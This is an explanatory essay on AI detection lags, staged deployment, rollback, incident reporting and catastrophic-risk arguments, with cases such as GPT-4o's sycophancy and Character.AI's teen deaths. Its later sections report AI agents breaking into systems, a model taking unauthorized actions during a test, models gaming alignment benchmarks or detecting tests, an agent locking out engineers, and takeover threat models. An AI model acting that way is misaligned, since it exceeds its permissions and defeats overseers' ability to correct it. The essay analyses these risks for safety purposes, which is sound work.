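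A company can switch off a model far faster than it can find out what the model has done. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company suspended both for all customers the same day. Anthropic understood that the government knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order responded to this suspected weakness, so the government did not have to wait until a customer was harmed.

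### Character.AI and under-18s

Character.AI opened its chatbot service to the public in September 2022. Users talk to invented characters, often for long periods, and some treat a character as a friend or romantic partner. Many of the early users were teenagers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public |
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta, aged 13, dies by suicide in Colorado |
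| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, dies by suicide in Florida |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues, and the company announces new protections for minors |
| September 2025 | Peralta's family sues |
| 29 October 2025 | Company announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 25 November 2025 | The ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | Company and Google agree to settle several families' lawsuits |
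| 12 October 2026 | Company announces its bankruptcy |

The detection lag was about two years if the protections of October 2024 count as recognition, and just over three years if recognition requires the company to accept that open-ended chat was unsuitable for minors. Neither step was an admission that the chatbot had caused a death, and the settlements did not resolve whether it had. The first death in the table became widely known after the second, so the apparent start of the harm moved earlier as more families came forward.

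The company held the conversations but could not easily have detected this harm from them. Its activity records look the same when a user dies as when a user loses interest. Death statistics would not have helped much either. Suppose two million teenagers use a service, and their suicide rate without it would be 10 per 100,000 a year. That is about 200 deaths a year, and chance would typically move the number by about 14, so ten more deaths caused by the service would not stand out. The evidence came from parents who read their children's messages afterwards, and it could show that a conversation was alarming more readily than what caused a death.

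Character.AI phased in its ban, starting with a two-hour daily limit, which gave teenagers a few weeks to adjust. OpenAI had given GPT-4o's users no such notice in August. The ban could protect only minors whom the company identified as minors, and it came after the reversibility window had closed for the children who had died and their families.

Bankruptcy limits even compensation. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the company's collapse after lawsuits over the deaths of minors. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3 percent of its former valuation. Anyone with an unpaid claim against the company may now have to compete with its other creditors, and the money can run out before they are paid.

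Users' conversations can also outlast the company. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). The proposed sale, which still needs a court's approval, would transfer adults' data to the buyer, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The service will keep running, according to the company's announcement of the auction result.

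### Whether faults are quick to find and harms to people slow

The table starts the clock at deployment, except for the two website incidents, where it starts on the date of the action.

| Episode | Detection lag | Time from recognition to correction | What the correction could not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | Less than a day for the first change, 2 days for the full rollback | Decisions people had made on its advice |
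| Claude's 2025 faults | About 4 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | Users' lost time, and faulty code they had not noticed |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days until the police knew | Little, because nobody had acted on the tip |
| Break-in of January 2026 | About 7 months | Notified by 9 September | The confidentiality of anything Claude had seen |
| Character.AI and minors | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 13 months | The children's lives |

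Character.AI had the longest lag of the five episodes and was the only one in which the main harm was to people's mental health. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because Character.AI would have a one in five chance of having the longest lag even if the kind of harm made no difference. The lags in the other four episodes also ranged from three days to seven months, so episodes involving "faults in output" did not all have short lags.

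The visibility of the harm explains more of the variation. Millions of people saw GPT-4o's flattery and knew how the model had behaved the week before. Claude's false tip was as plainly wrong as any flattering answer, but nobody was watching when Claude sent it. Harm to people can also come to light quickly if a single conversation reveals it, as happened with the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa.

GPT-4o gives a better comparison because both cases involved the same company and model. OpenAI recognized the sudden increase in flattery within three days. A lawsuit alleging that ordinary GPT-4o had contributed to a teenager's death came more than 15 months after the model's launch. That fits the idea that gradual harms in private conversations take longer to find, although the cause of the death remains in dispute.

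Companies also decide which of their own faults to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts, while a company that never looked for faults would have none to report. Counting published cases could therefore make the more careful company look worse.

These products are also new, which further limits the comparison. ChatGPT became available to the public in November 2022, so every harm recognized in it so far was detected within about four years. If chatbots have harms that take as long to recognize as the drug safety problems that Downing, Shah and colleagues studied, about half of those present at ChatGPT's launch would still be unknown.

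## Designing staged deployment and rollback

Staged deployment means releasing a system to successively larger groups and deciding at each step whether to continue. It protects people only if a stage can reveal the harm. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users first, and the trial did not reveal the update's sycophancy. Whether a stage can reveal a harm depends on how many people it includes, how long it lasts, and whom the organization compares them with.

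### How many people a stage needs

Suppose a system injures one user in 10,000 in a way that never happens otherwise. If each user has a probability p of injury, the chance that n users all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For a 95 percent chance of at least one injury, the chance of none must be 5 percent:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p.

By the rule of three, a stage needs about 3/p users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury that occurs at rate p. Detecting an injury that affects one user in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 users, or 300,000 if only one injured user in ten reports it. If 30,000 people use a system and nobody is injured, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 10,000.

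Most harms also happen to people who never touch the system, so the organization needs a comparison group. Suppose 1.0 percent of people default on a debt within six months anyway, and a system raises that to 1.1 percent. The usual formula for the size of each of two equal groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's "power"). With rates of 0.010 and 0.011, each group needs about 163,000 people.

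| Harm | Users exposed | Comparison group | Extra people harmed during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury with no other cause, 1 user in 1,000 | 3,000 | None | 3 |
| Injury with no other cause, 1 user in 10,000 | 30,000 | None | 3 |
| Common outcome rises from 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 | 2,300 | 23 |
| Common outcome rises from 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 163,000 | 163 |
| Common outcome rises from 1.0% to 1.05% | 637,000 | 637,000 | 319 |

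In both the first and fourth rows, the harm affects one extra person in 1,000, but detecting it in the fourth requires data on more than a hundred times as many people. A school district with 50,000 pupils could never detect the fourth-row harm in its own data.

### A harm that takes six months to appear

In a hypothetical example, a bank with 10 million customers builds an AI assistant that suggests which bills to pay first. For one user in 1,000, the assistant's advice in the first few days leads to a default six months later. The bank plans to release the assistant to more customers every week.

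| Start of | Customers using the assistant | Extra defaults so far | Extra defaults still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Week 2 | 1 million | 0 | 1,000 |
| Week 3 | 5 million | 0 | 5,000 |
| Week 4 | 10 million | 0 | 10,000 |

Every weekly review finds nothing wrong. A bigger trial would not help, since even a one-week test on all 10 million customers would find no extra defaults, making the difference between the groups in the formula zero. The first extra defaults appear in week 27, when the bank can no longer prevent the other 9,900.

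The bank could instead give the assistant to 163,000 customers chosen at random, hold the release there for six months, and take another month to analyze the results. About 163 of these customers would default because of the advice, and the bank would have an 80 percent chance of finding the problem.

The other 9.8 million customers would wait seven months. If the assistant saves each user $3 a month, they would give up about $207 million in total, or $21,000 for each default the delay could prevent. The expected cost per prevented default is higher if there is a chance that the assistant is harmless. The bank might reasonably accept that cost if a default means losing a home, but not if it means a late fee.

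### Rules for the stages, and what they cost

The example suggests a first rule, which is that each stage should last longer than the outcome takes to appear, counting from the day the last person joins. If the bank checked the results when only half of the defaults had appeared, it would need about 328,000 people per group instead of 163,000. If the outcome takes years, the bank can watch for an earlier sign, such as a missed payment, but that is only a proxy for default.

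*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for updating prediction models that accounts for the delay before true outcomes are known. Checks that need the true outcome use only data old enough for that outcome to be available, while checks on the quality of incoming data can react immediately. A company can therefore detect corrupted data on the first day, even if it takes months to learn that the model's advice was bad.

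A large service can keep an unexposed group by withholding the assistant from a small share of its customers. Once nearly all 10 million customers have the assistant, a random group of about 78,000 (less than 1 percent) without it gives the same statistical power as the two groups of 163,000. Those customers miss any benefit the assistant brings, and some may use a rival's assistant anyway.

The organization needs to hold back more people if the system also affects people who don't use it, as a social media feed can. It must then hold back whole towns or schools, whose members resemble one another. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of 0.01 between people in the same town, it needs 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11 times as many people as it would if it held back individuals.

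The bank also has to choose its audit measure before the release. It should track defaults rather than use of the assistant or customer satisfaction, because people may like advice that later ruins them. Customers also owe money to other lenders, so the bank must buy credit records and ask customers for permission to use them.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out stricter conditions for AI agents that modify themselves. The developer freezes each proposed update before drawing the audit sample, and decides in advance how much improvement to require and how much loss to tolerate. If anyone uses the audit results to revise the update, the revised version needs a new sample. The developer also compares important abilities with those of a fixed reference version, because ten updates that each lose one point against their predecessor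 lose ten points in total. These conditions use up a lot of test data. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, but not on a real agent.

Teams also need to fix stopping rules early. An analyst who checks the accumulating data five times, at the usual 5 percent level each time, has about a 14 percent chance of raising a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Stricter thresholds lower that chance but delay real alarms. Lonkar also gives every mandatory check an owner and a prescribed action if it fails. The owner should be able to stop the release without the launch team's consent and should not have pay that depends on the launch, although such an owner will sometimes stop a good product.

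The last rule limits growth to what the organization could still undo. If it can restore C people in time, and h is the highest rate of harm that is plausible given the evidence, it should expose no more than C/h people. Suppose the bank can rescue 2,000 customers from default and cannot rule out a harm rate of 1 percent before the trial. It can then expose 200,000 people, enough for the first stage. If the two groups of 163,000 show no difference, the highest plausible rate of extra harm falls to about 0.07 percent, and the limit rises to 2.9 million. To go straight to all 10 million customers, the bank would need the staff and money to rescue about 6,800.

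Staging can do more harm than good when mistakes are minor. Sadeghian and colleagues tested their system, which puts every retrained model through two trial stages and rolls back those that fail, on 13 streams of data. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for a single wrong prediction, removing the trial stages and the rollback improved results on 11 of the 13. The full system beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, but only within a limited range of higher retraining penalties. Their score counts every wrong prediction equally, so preventing irreparable harm, the main reason to stage a release, earns no extra credit.

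### What rollback requires

A company can roll back only if it has kept the earlier version, including the model's instructions and settings as well as its weights (the numbers set in training). It also needs data that the old version can use. If a bank's new assistant writes notes about each customer, the old assistant may be unable to read them, or may read them and repeat any bad advice in them. Restoring last month's notes solves that problem but also erases a month of useful information. The bank could avoid this by labelling each note with the version that wrote it.

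Rollbacks can fail, so organizations have to rehearse them. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly upgraded the skills of a simulated robot. By the sixth round, 60 percent of activations were unsafe without checks and none were with staged checks, though the robot's success rate was 67.4 percent with the staged checks instead of 72.9. Shadow deployment, a stage in which the new version receives live inputs but controls nothing, revealed 40 percent of the faults in upgrades, all of which isolated testing had missed. When a new version went wrong after activation, rollback succeeded only 79.8 percent of the time.

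Ten successful rollback rehearsals in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 26 percent. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one rollback in ten will fail, a company needs 29 successes in a row. Each rehearsal takes staff time and may interrupt the service.

Sometimes no earlier version is safe, and the organization needs another way to do the work. Arkansas had no such alternative when a court stopped its home-care algorithm. A bank that keeps a few human advisers has a fallback, but it has to pay them even while the AI assistant is working well. The advisers also need regular cases to stay competent.

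Rollback doesn't reverse what a system has already done outside the company. The company needs compensating actions for that, such as recalling a payment, sending a correction, or telling the police that a tip was false. It can take these only if it has logged every external action and its recipient. Some actions, such as revealing a secret, have no compensating action.

### The CrowdStrike outage

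On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. It took about ten days to bring 99 percent of the affected software back online. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and repairing its computers could not undo the disruption to passengers.

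CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent these configuration files to everyone at once because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. The automated check that should have caught the error had a bug. A short first stage would have exposed the error, because the computers crashed almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 10,000 machines and waited an hour, it would probably have spared more than 8 million others, but customers would have waited an hour longer for protection against new attacks. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files.

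The outage also shows that a rollback needs a route to the affected machines that the fault cannot block. An AI agent that manages a company's servers could create the same problem by locking out the engineers who need to switch it off.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy the file, run it offline, modify it and pass it on. The company can take down its own copy and change the licence, but it can't find or delete the rest. If 100,000 people download a model and 99.9 percent of them delete it on request, 100 people still have copies, and any of them can spread it again.

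In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them publicly, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove the copies. Restricting who receives the weights is therefore only a temporary safeguard.

A developer can still stage the steps leading up to publication. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse between releases. Offering a model through the company's own servers first would give similar information and let the company withdraw the model if needed. Outside researchers would have to wait for full access, which they need for some kinds of safety work. Even a long hosted period would reveal only the uses that people try on the hosted version, where the company can block modifications that it cannot block after publication.

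### Certifying reversibility and preventing irreversible actions

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) proposes that regulators certify whether a company can roll back its AI products. His mathematical model separates cheap, reversible patches from expensive changes such as a new base model. He warns that certification would change nothing unless it rested on practical tests, including how long a rollback takes and whether the company can isolate the parts that depend on the new version.

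The paper is purely theoretical, and it uses "reversibility" narrowly to mean the cost of reworking the product after a new owner takes over an indebted company. This does not include restoring people whom the product has harmed, so a company could earn Buhai's certificate without reversing any past decisions. A certificate for the public's benefit should also cover logs, compensating actions and funds for repair.

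*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves that detection and rollback cannot substitute for prevention when actions are irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, also argue that companies whose agents share one underlying model can all fail together, so adding more agents does not spread the risk.

The proof depends on the assumption that a review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That is true if an agent sends money the moment it decides to. If the bank holds large transfers for a day, a reviewer who detects a bad one can cancel it before it becomes irreversible. A company can therefore remove the agent's ability to take such an action entirely, or add a delay between the decision and its effect. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, so they don't show which option is better for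 a given system.

A delay helps only if someone notices the problem during it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that can halt an agent or alert a person. It calls for stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, when the agent has many tools or a lasting memory, and when it can take actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting records or writing to people. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm operators or miss serious failures.

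A monitor can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Reviewers would face about 10,000 alarms a day, only nine of them real. If only 20,000 of the actions are irreversible and the monitor checks only those, it would raise about 200 false alarms a day, which a small team could handle. Such monitors suit faults that are visible in a single action, like Claude's false police tip. They would miss the bank's bad advice, because each answer looks reasonable when the assistant gives it.

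### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Companies that discover a serious fault increasingly have to report it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

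| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious security breach, such as theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
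| California | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to suspect it. They can shorten the time until others find out, but they don't shorten the company's own delay in noticing. Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit for Claude's false police tip, because most of the delay came before the company discovered the tip. A strict deadline may also give a company a reason to monitor less closely, unless the law requires monitoring.

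The state laws cover a narrow range of events, mostly related to catastrophic risks. Neither law was written for harms like a gradual rise in defaults, which can't be seen in any single incident.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

AI companies already use their models to help develop better ones, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that this cycle could accelerate beyond human control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects a general pause but proposes a different kind of stage, a speed limit, as one of five principles for legislation. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait substantially longer.

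Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company also postponed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, which freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

Critics who want a slower pace say the waiting period is too short. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing down so that risk prevention can keep up, and suggests that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

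Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if the rule applied to every small improvement from January 2027. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait and an international agreement. Both estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment inadequate.

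A company might also cap the computing power it spends on making models more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) tentatively rates such a cap as equal to or slightly better than a deployment lag, because the cap slows research immediately. A company could also use both.

Others object to the regulation itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had argued before the November proposal that product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline AI companies. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without anyone having to choose a number of days. But it depends on someone tracing the harm to the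 product while the company can still pay, and Character.AI went bankrupt within about two years of the first lawsuit over a child's death. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but insufficient.

Waiting might also help China catch up. But *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this advantage is more durable than a few months' lead in research. That argument depends on export controls continuing to work.

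### Which delays the wait could cover

A waiting period can catch a fault only if people find and correct the fault before the period ends. The table applies waiting periods of three different lengths to the faults of 2025 and 2026, assuming that each fault began on the first day of the period.

| Episode | Time until correction or notice | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 5 days | Covered | Covered | Covered |
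| Claude's server faults | About 38 days | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Claude's false police tip | 81 days | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Claude's break-in of January 2026 | More than 7 months | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Character.AI and minors | At least 2 years | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A 90-day wait would miss most slow harms. If a type of harm takes a median of 4.2 years to recognize, as new drug safety problems did in the study by Downing, Shah and colleagues, and discovery is equally likely at any time, the wait would reveal about 4 percent of cases. The chance also depends on what the company does with the model in the meantime. No faults would surface if the model sat unused, but Amodei's proposal restricts only one use, so customers and testers could still find them.

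The faults that matter most here are ones a model could pass on to its successor, for example by writing flawed training code or choosing bad training data. Nobody knows how long these faults take to find. Once a model has contributed to its successor, the developer has to trace and check everything it contributed, as well as withdraw the model. Delaying that contribution by 60 to 90 days lets the developer deal with any fault found in that time by withdrawing one model, even if the delay doesn't help anyone notice faults sooner.

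## Catastrophic risks where correction would come too late

Staged releases, waiting periods and rollbacks work only if somebody can still correct a system after discovering that it does harm. Schools, hospitals and lenders never lost that ability. Atlanta acted too late to help many of the pupils whose answers staff had altered, but it could still protect those who took the test the following year. Some researchers worry that AI could cause harm that would leave nobody able to make corrections.

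### The argument from irreversible catastrophe

The argument has three premises:

1. Some harms destroy people's ability to correct them.
2. An optimized system can look successful while such a harm builds up.
3. People may come to depend on the system before anyone with the power to correct it recognizes the harm.

If all three are true, society cannot rely on correcting the harm afterwards and needs to prevent it.

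The first premise changes how much a late correction can help. When the hypothetical employment ministry changed its target 84 months after deployment, 1,800 people could still recover because the program had harmed them recently. A harm that destroys the ability to correct it ends the reversibility window for everyone at once, including people harmed the day before.

Correction might still come in time. Suppose the window closes ten years after deployment and a response takes one year, which leaves nine years for recognition. If half of such harms come to light within four years, and discovery is equally likely at any time, the chance of recognizing one soon enough is

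1 − 2^(−9/4) = 79%.

With a five-year window, the chance falls to 50 percent. A bank could accept a 21 percent chance of missing a minor billing fault because it can fix the fault later. A permanent catastrophe can't be fixed, so the same odds justify spending far more on prevention. The economic option-value case for waiting depends on the same asymmetry.

### Three accounts of how it could happen

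In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) expects machine learning to increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He thought catastrophe would probably not come from a malicious AI suddenly overpowering its creators. Trial and error works well on goals with quick, measurable results, such as persuading a customer to buy something, but badly on goals such as helping that customer choose wisely. As machine learning improves, the measurable goals take precedence. A company might at first raise its profits by making better products, and later by manipulating its customers.

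For a while, people can fix each failure by improving the proxy or adding a rule. Eventually this repair work also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand it to systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said the window would then close because people would have no alternative to a collective system much more powerful than they are, and the system could stop them from changing it. Most workers would be AI systems, and almost none would want the changes reversed. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described a world where very few humans understand the most important fields. He still thought people would probably avoid catastrophe.

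*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their institutions through incremental progress in AI, without any single transformative advance. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes. Suppose a government raises 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, so that a general strike would threaten it. If AI takes over most work and the share falls to 10 percent, the government could ignore a strike much more easily. It might still hold elections, but it would have less reason to keep voters content. Losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture can also reinforce one another.

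Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms, usually classed as ethical or social risks, could also build up until they pass critical thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a series of lesser disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers the catastrophe. That event need not be large, since a country whose people no longer trust the news or one another might fail to recover from a cyberattack that it would once have survived.

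The table applies the terms "detection lag" and "reversibility window" to each account. Some entries are inferences from the mechanisms.

| Account | First warning | Who could recognize it | What closes the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's slow-rolling catastrophe | A measured result improves while an independent check on it does not | Auditors, while humans still understand the field | People depend on systems that they cannot replace or overrule |
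| Gradual disempowerment | Wages shrink as a share of income, and institutions respond less to the public | Statistical offices, and people who are losing influence | Institutions no longer need people, who then have nothing to bargain with |
| Accumulative catastrophe | Society takes longer to recover from ordinary shocks | Anyone who tracks several kinds of harm together | The damage passes a threshold before a shock arrives |
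| Decisive catastrophe | A model shows dangerous abilities or deceives its testers | Developers and outside evaluators | An AI system kills people or takes control before anyone can stop it |

In the three gradual accounts, recognition may be the hardest step. The ministry had one minister who could change the target, but no single office can correct an economy or a culture. Christiano expected that there might be no particular moment when people agreed things had gone wrong. Even many credible warnings could then fail to produce recognition, because nobody who believed them would have enough power to act.

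The gradual accounts also assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in its critique of Kasirzadeh's scenario and of gradual disempowerment. This assumption is questionable because advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors. If AI disrupted the economy badly enough to weaken those, its own progress might slow and give people time to respond.

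### The evidence dilemma

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 independent experts guided the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations.

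The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned only that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The newer wording adds that they might become entrenched, so both acting and waiting could have irreversible effects. A licensing scheme, for example, may give officials and companies a reason to defend it even if it protects nobody. A legislature can reduce that risk by giving the law an expiry date, but it has no similar way to limit how long a catastrophe lasts. The arguments for acting early and for waiting are fairly evenly balanced when society can undo the harm, but permanent harms favour acting earlier on weaker evidence, as long as the measure is easy to repeal.

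The 2025 edition also described two approaches that may reduce the dilemma. Companies and governments can decide in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguard, or they can require evidence of safety before a release. Both approaches work only if someone can interpret the evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. One section considers misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. If the misalignment is known, or appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic judges that it would probably prevent a catastrophe arising from its own internal use of the model, whether the threat is reversible or irreversible. If the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, Anthropic considers prevention only "somewhat likely", but it also considers such misalignment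 very unlikely to exist. Anthropic therefore relies more on the absence of this kind of misalignment, which would be the hardest to detect, than on its ability to prevent the resulting catastrophe.

The report lists several ways this assessment could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities, or detect that they are being tested more often, than Anthropic believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

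In their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

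The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. The conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 and much less so about later ones. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the reassurance weakens with each stronger model, and Anthropic would need better methods to detect when it no longer holds.

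A second assessment shows how this can affect an early warning. Anthropic has a threshold for when its models might start to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

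METR had much more access this time, but that did not settle the question. Much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

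Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training taught the model to game them. She also thinks nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Her point about benchmarks supports the second premise, because a score could improve while the danger it is supposed to measure grows.

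### Whether smaller accidents will give warning

Smaller accidents might alert people before a catastrophe, and in the summer of 2026 they did prompt action. In July, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Anthropic disclosed three of Claude's break-ins on 30 July and announced changes to its security and training a month later. METR's president testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

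These responses were much faster than those to the veterans' waiting lists or the mortgage models, but some warnings had come earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier documents about its models, but it made the changes only after real break-ins.

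People can disagree about what an accident reveals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies, that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The distinction matters because a company that blames a configuration error may fix the configuration and leave the model alone. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August that a configuration error could not explain. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions.

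A break-in is easy to investigate because it has a victim and a date. Accidents like these are most useful as warnings of a decisive catastrophe, but only if dangerous models misbehave openly before they can hide it. They are less useful as warnings of a gradual loss of human influence, which might happen without any accident.

### How quickly dependence grows

The third premise is weaker where institutions adopt AI slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users do not refute this. A hospital whose doctors look things up with a chatbot can stop immediately, but one that has handed its prescribing over to AI and dismissed its pharmacists cannot.

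AI companies face fewer obstacles. Calvin's list also includes the claim that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks, which Amodei described as ordinary business. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect bottlenecks at these companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This result is compatible with METR's finding, since a model could greatly speed up the checkable parts of research before it could run a whole project.

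Institutions may be able to control AI even if it advances faster than they do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a capability–control gap, G, as the capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it. They point out that safeguards may still be more than adequate as the gap widens, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

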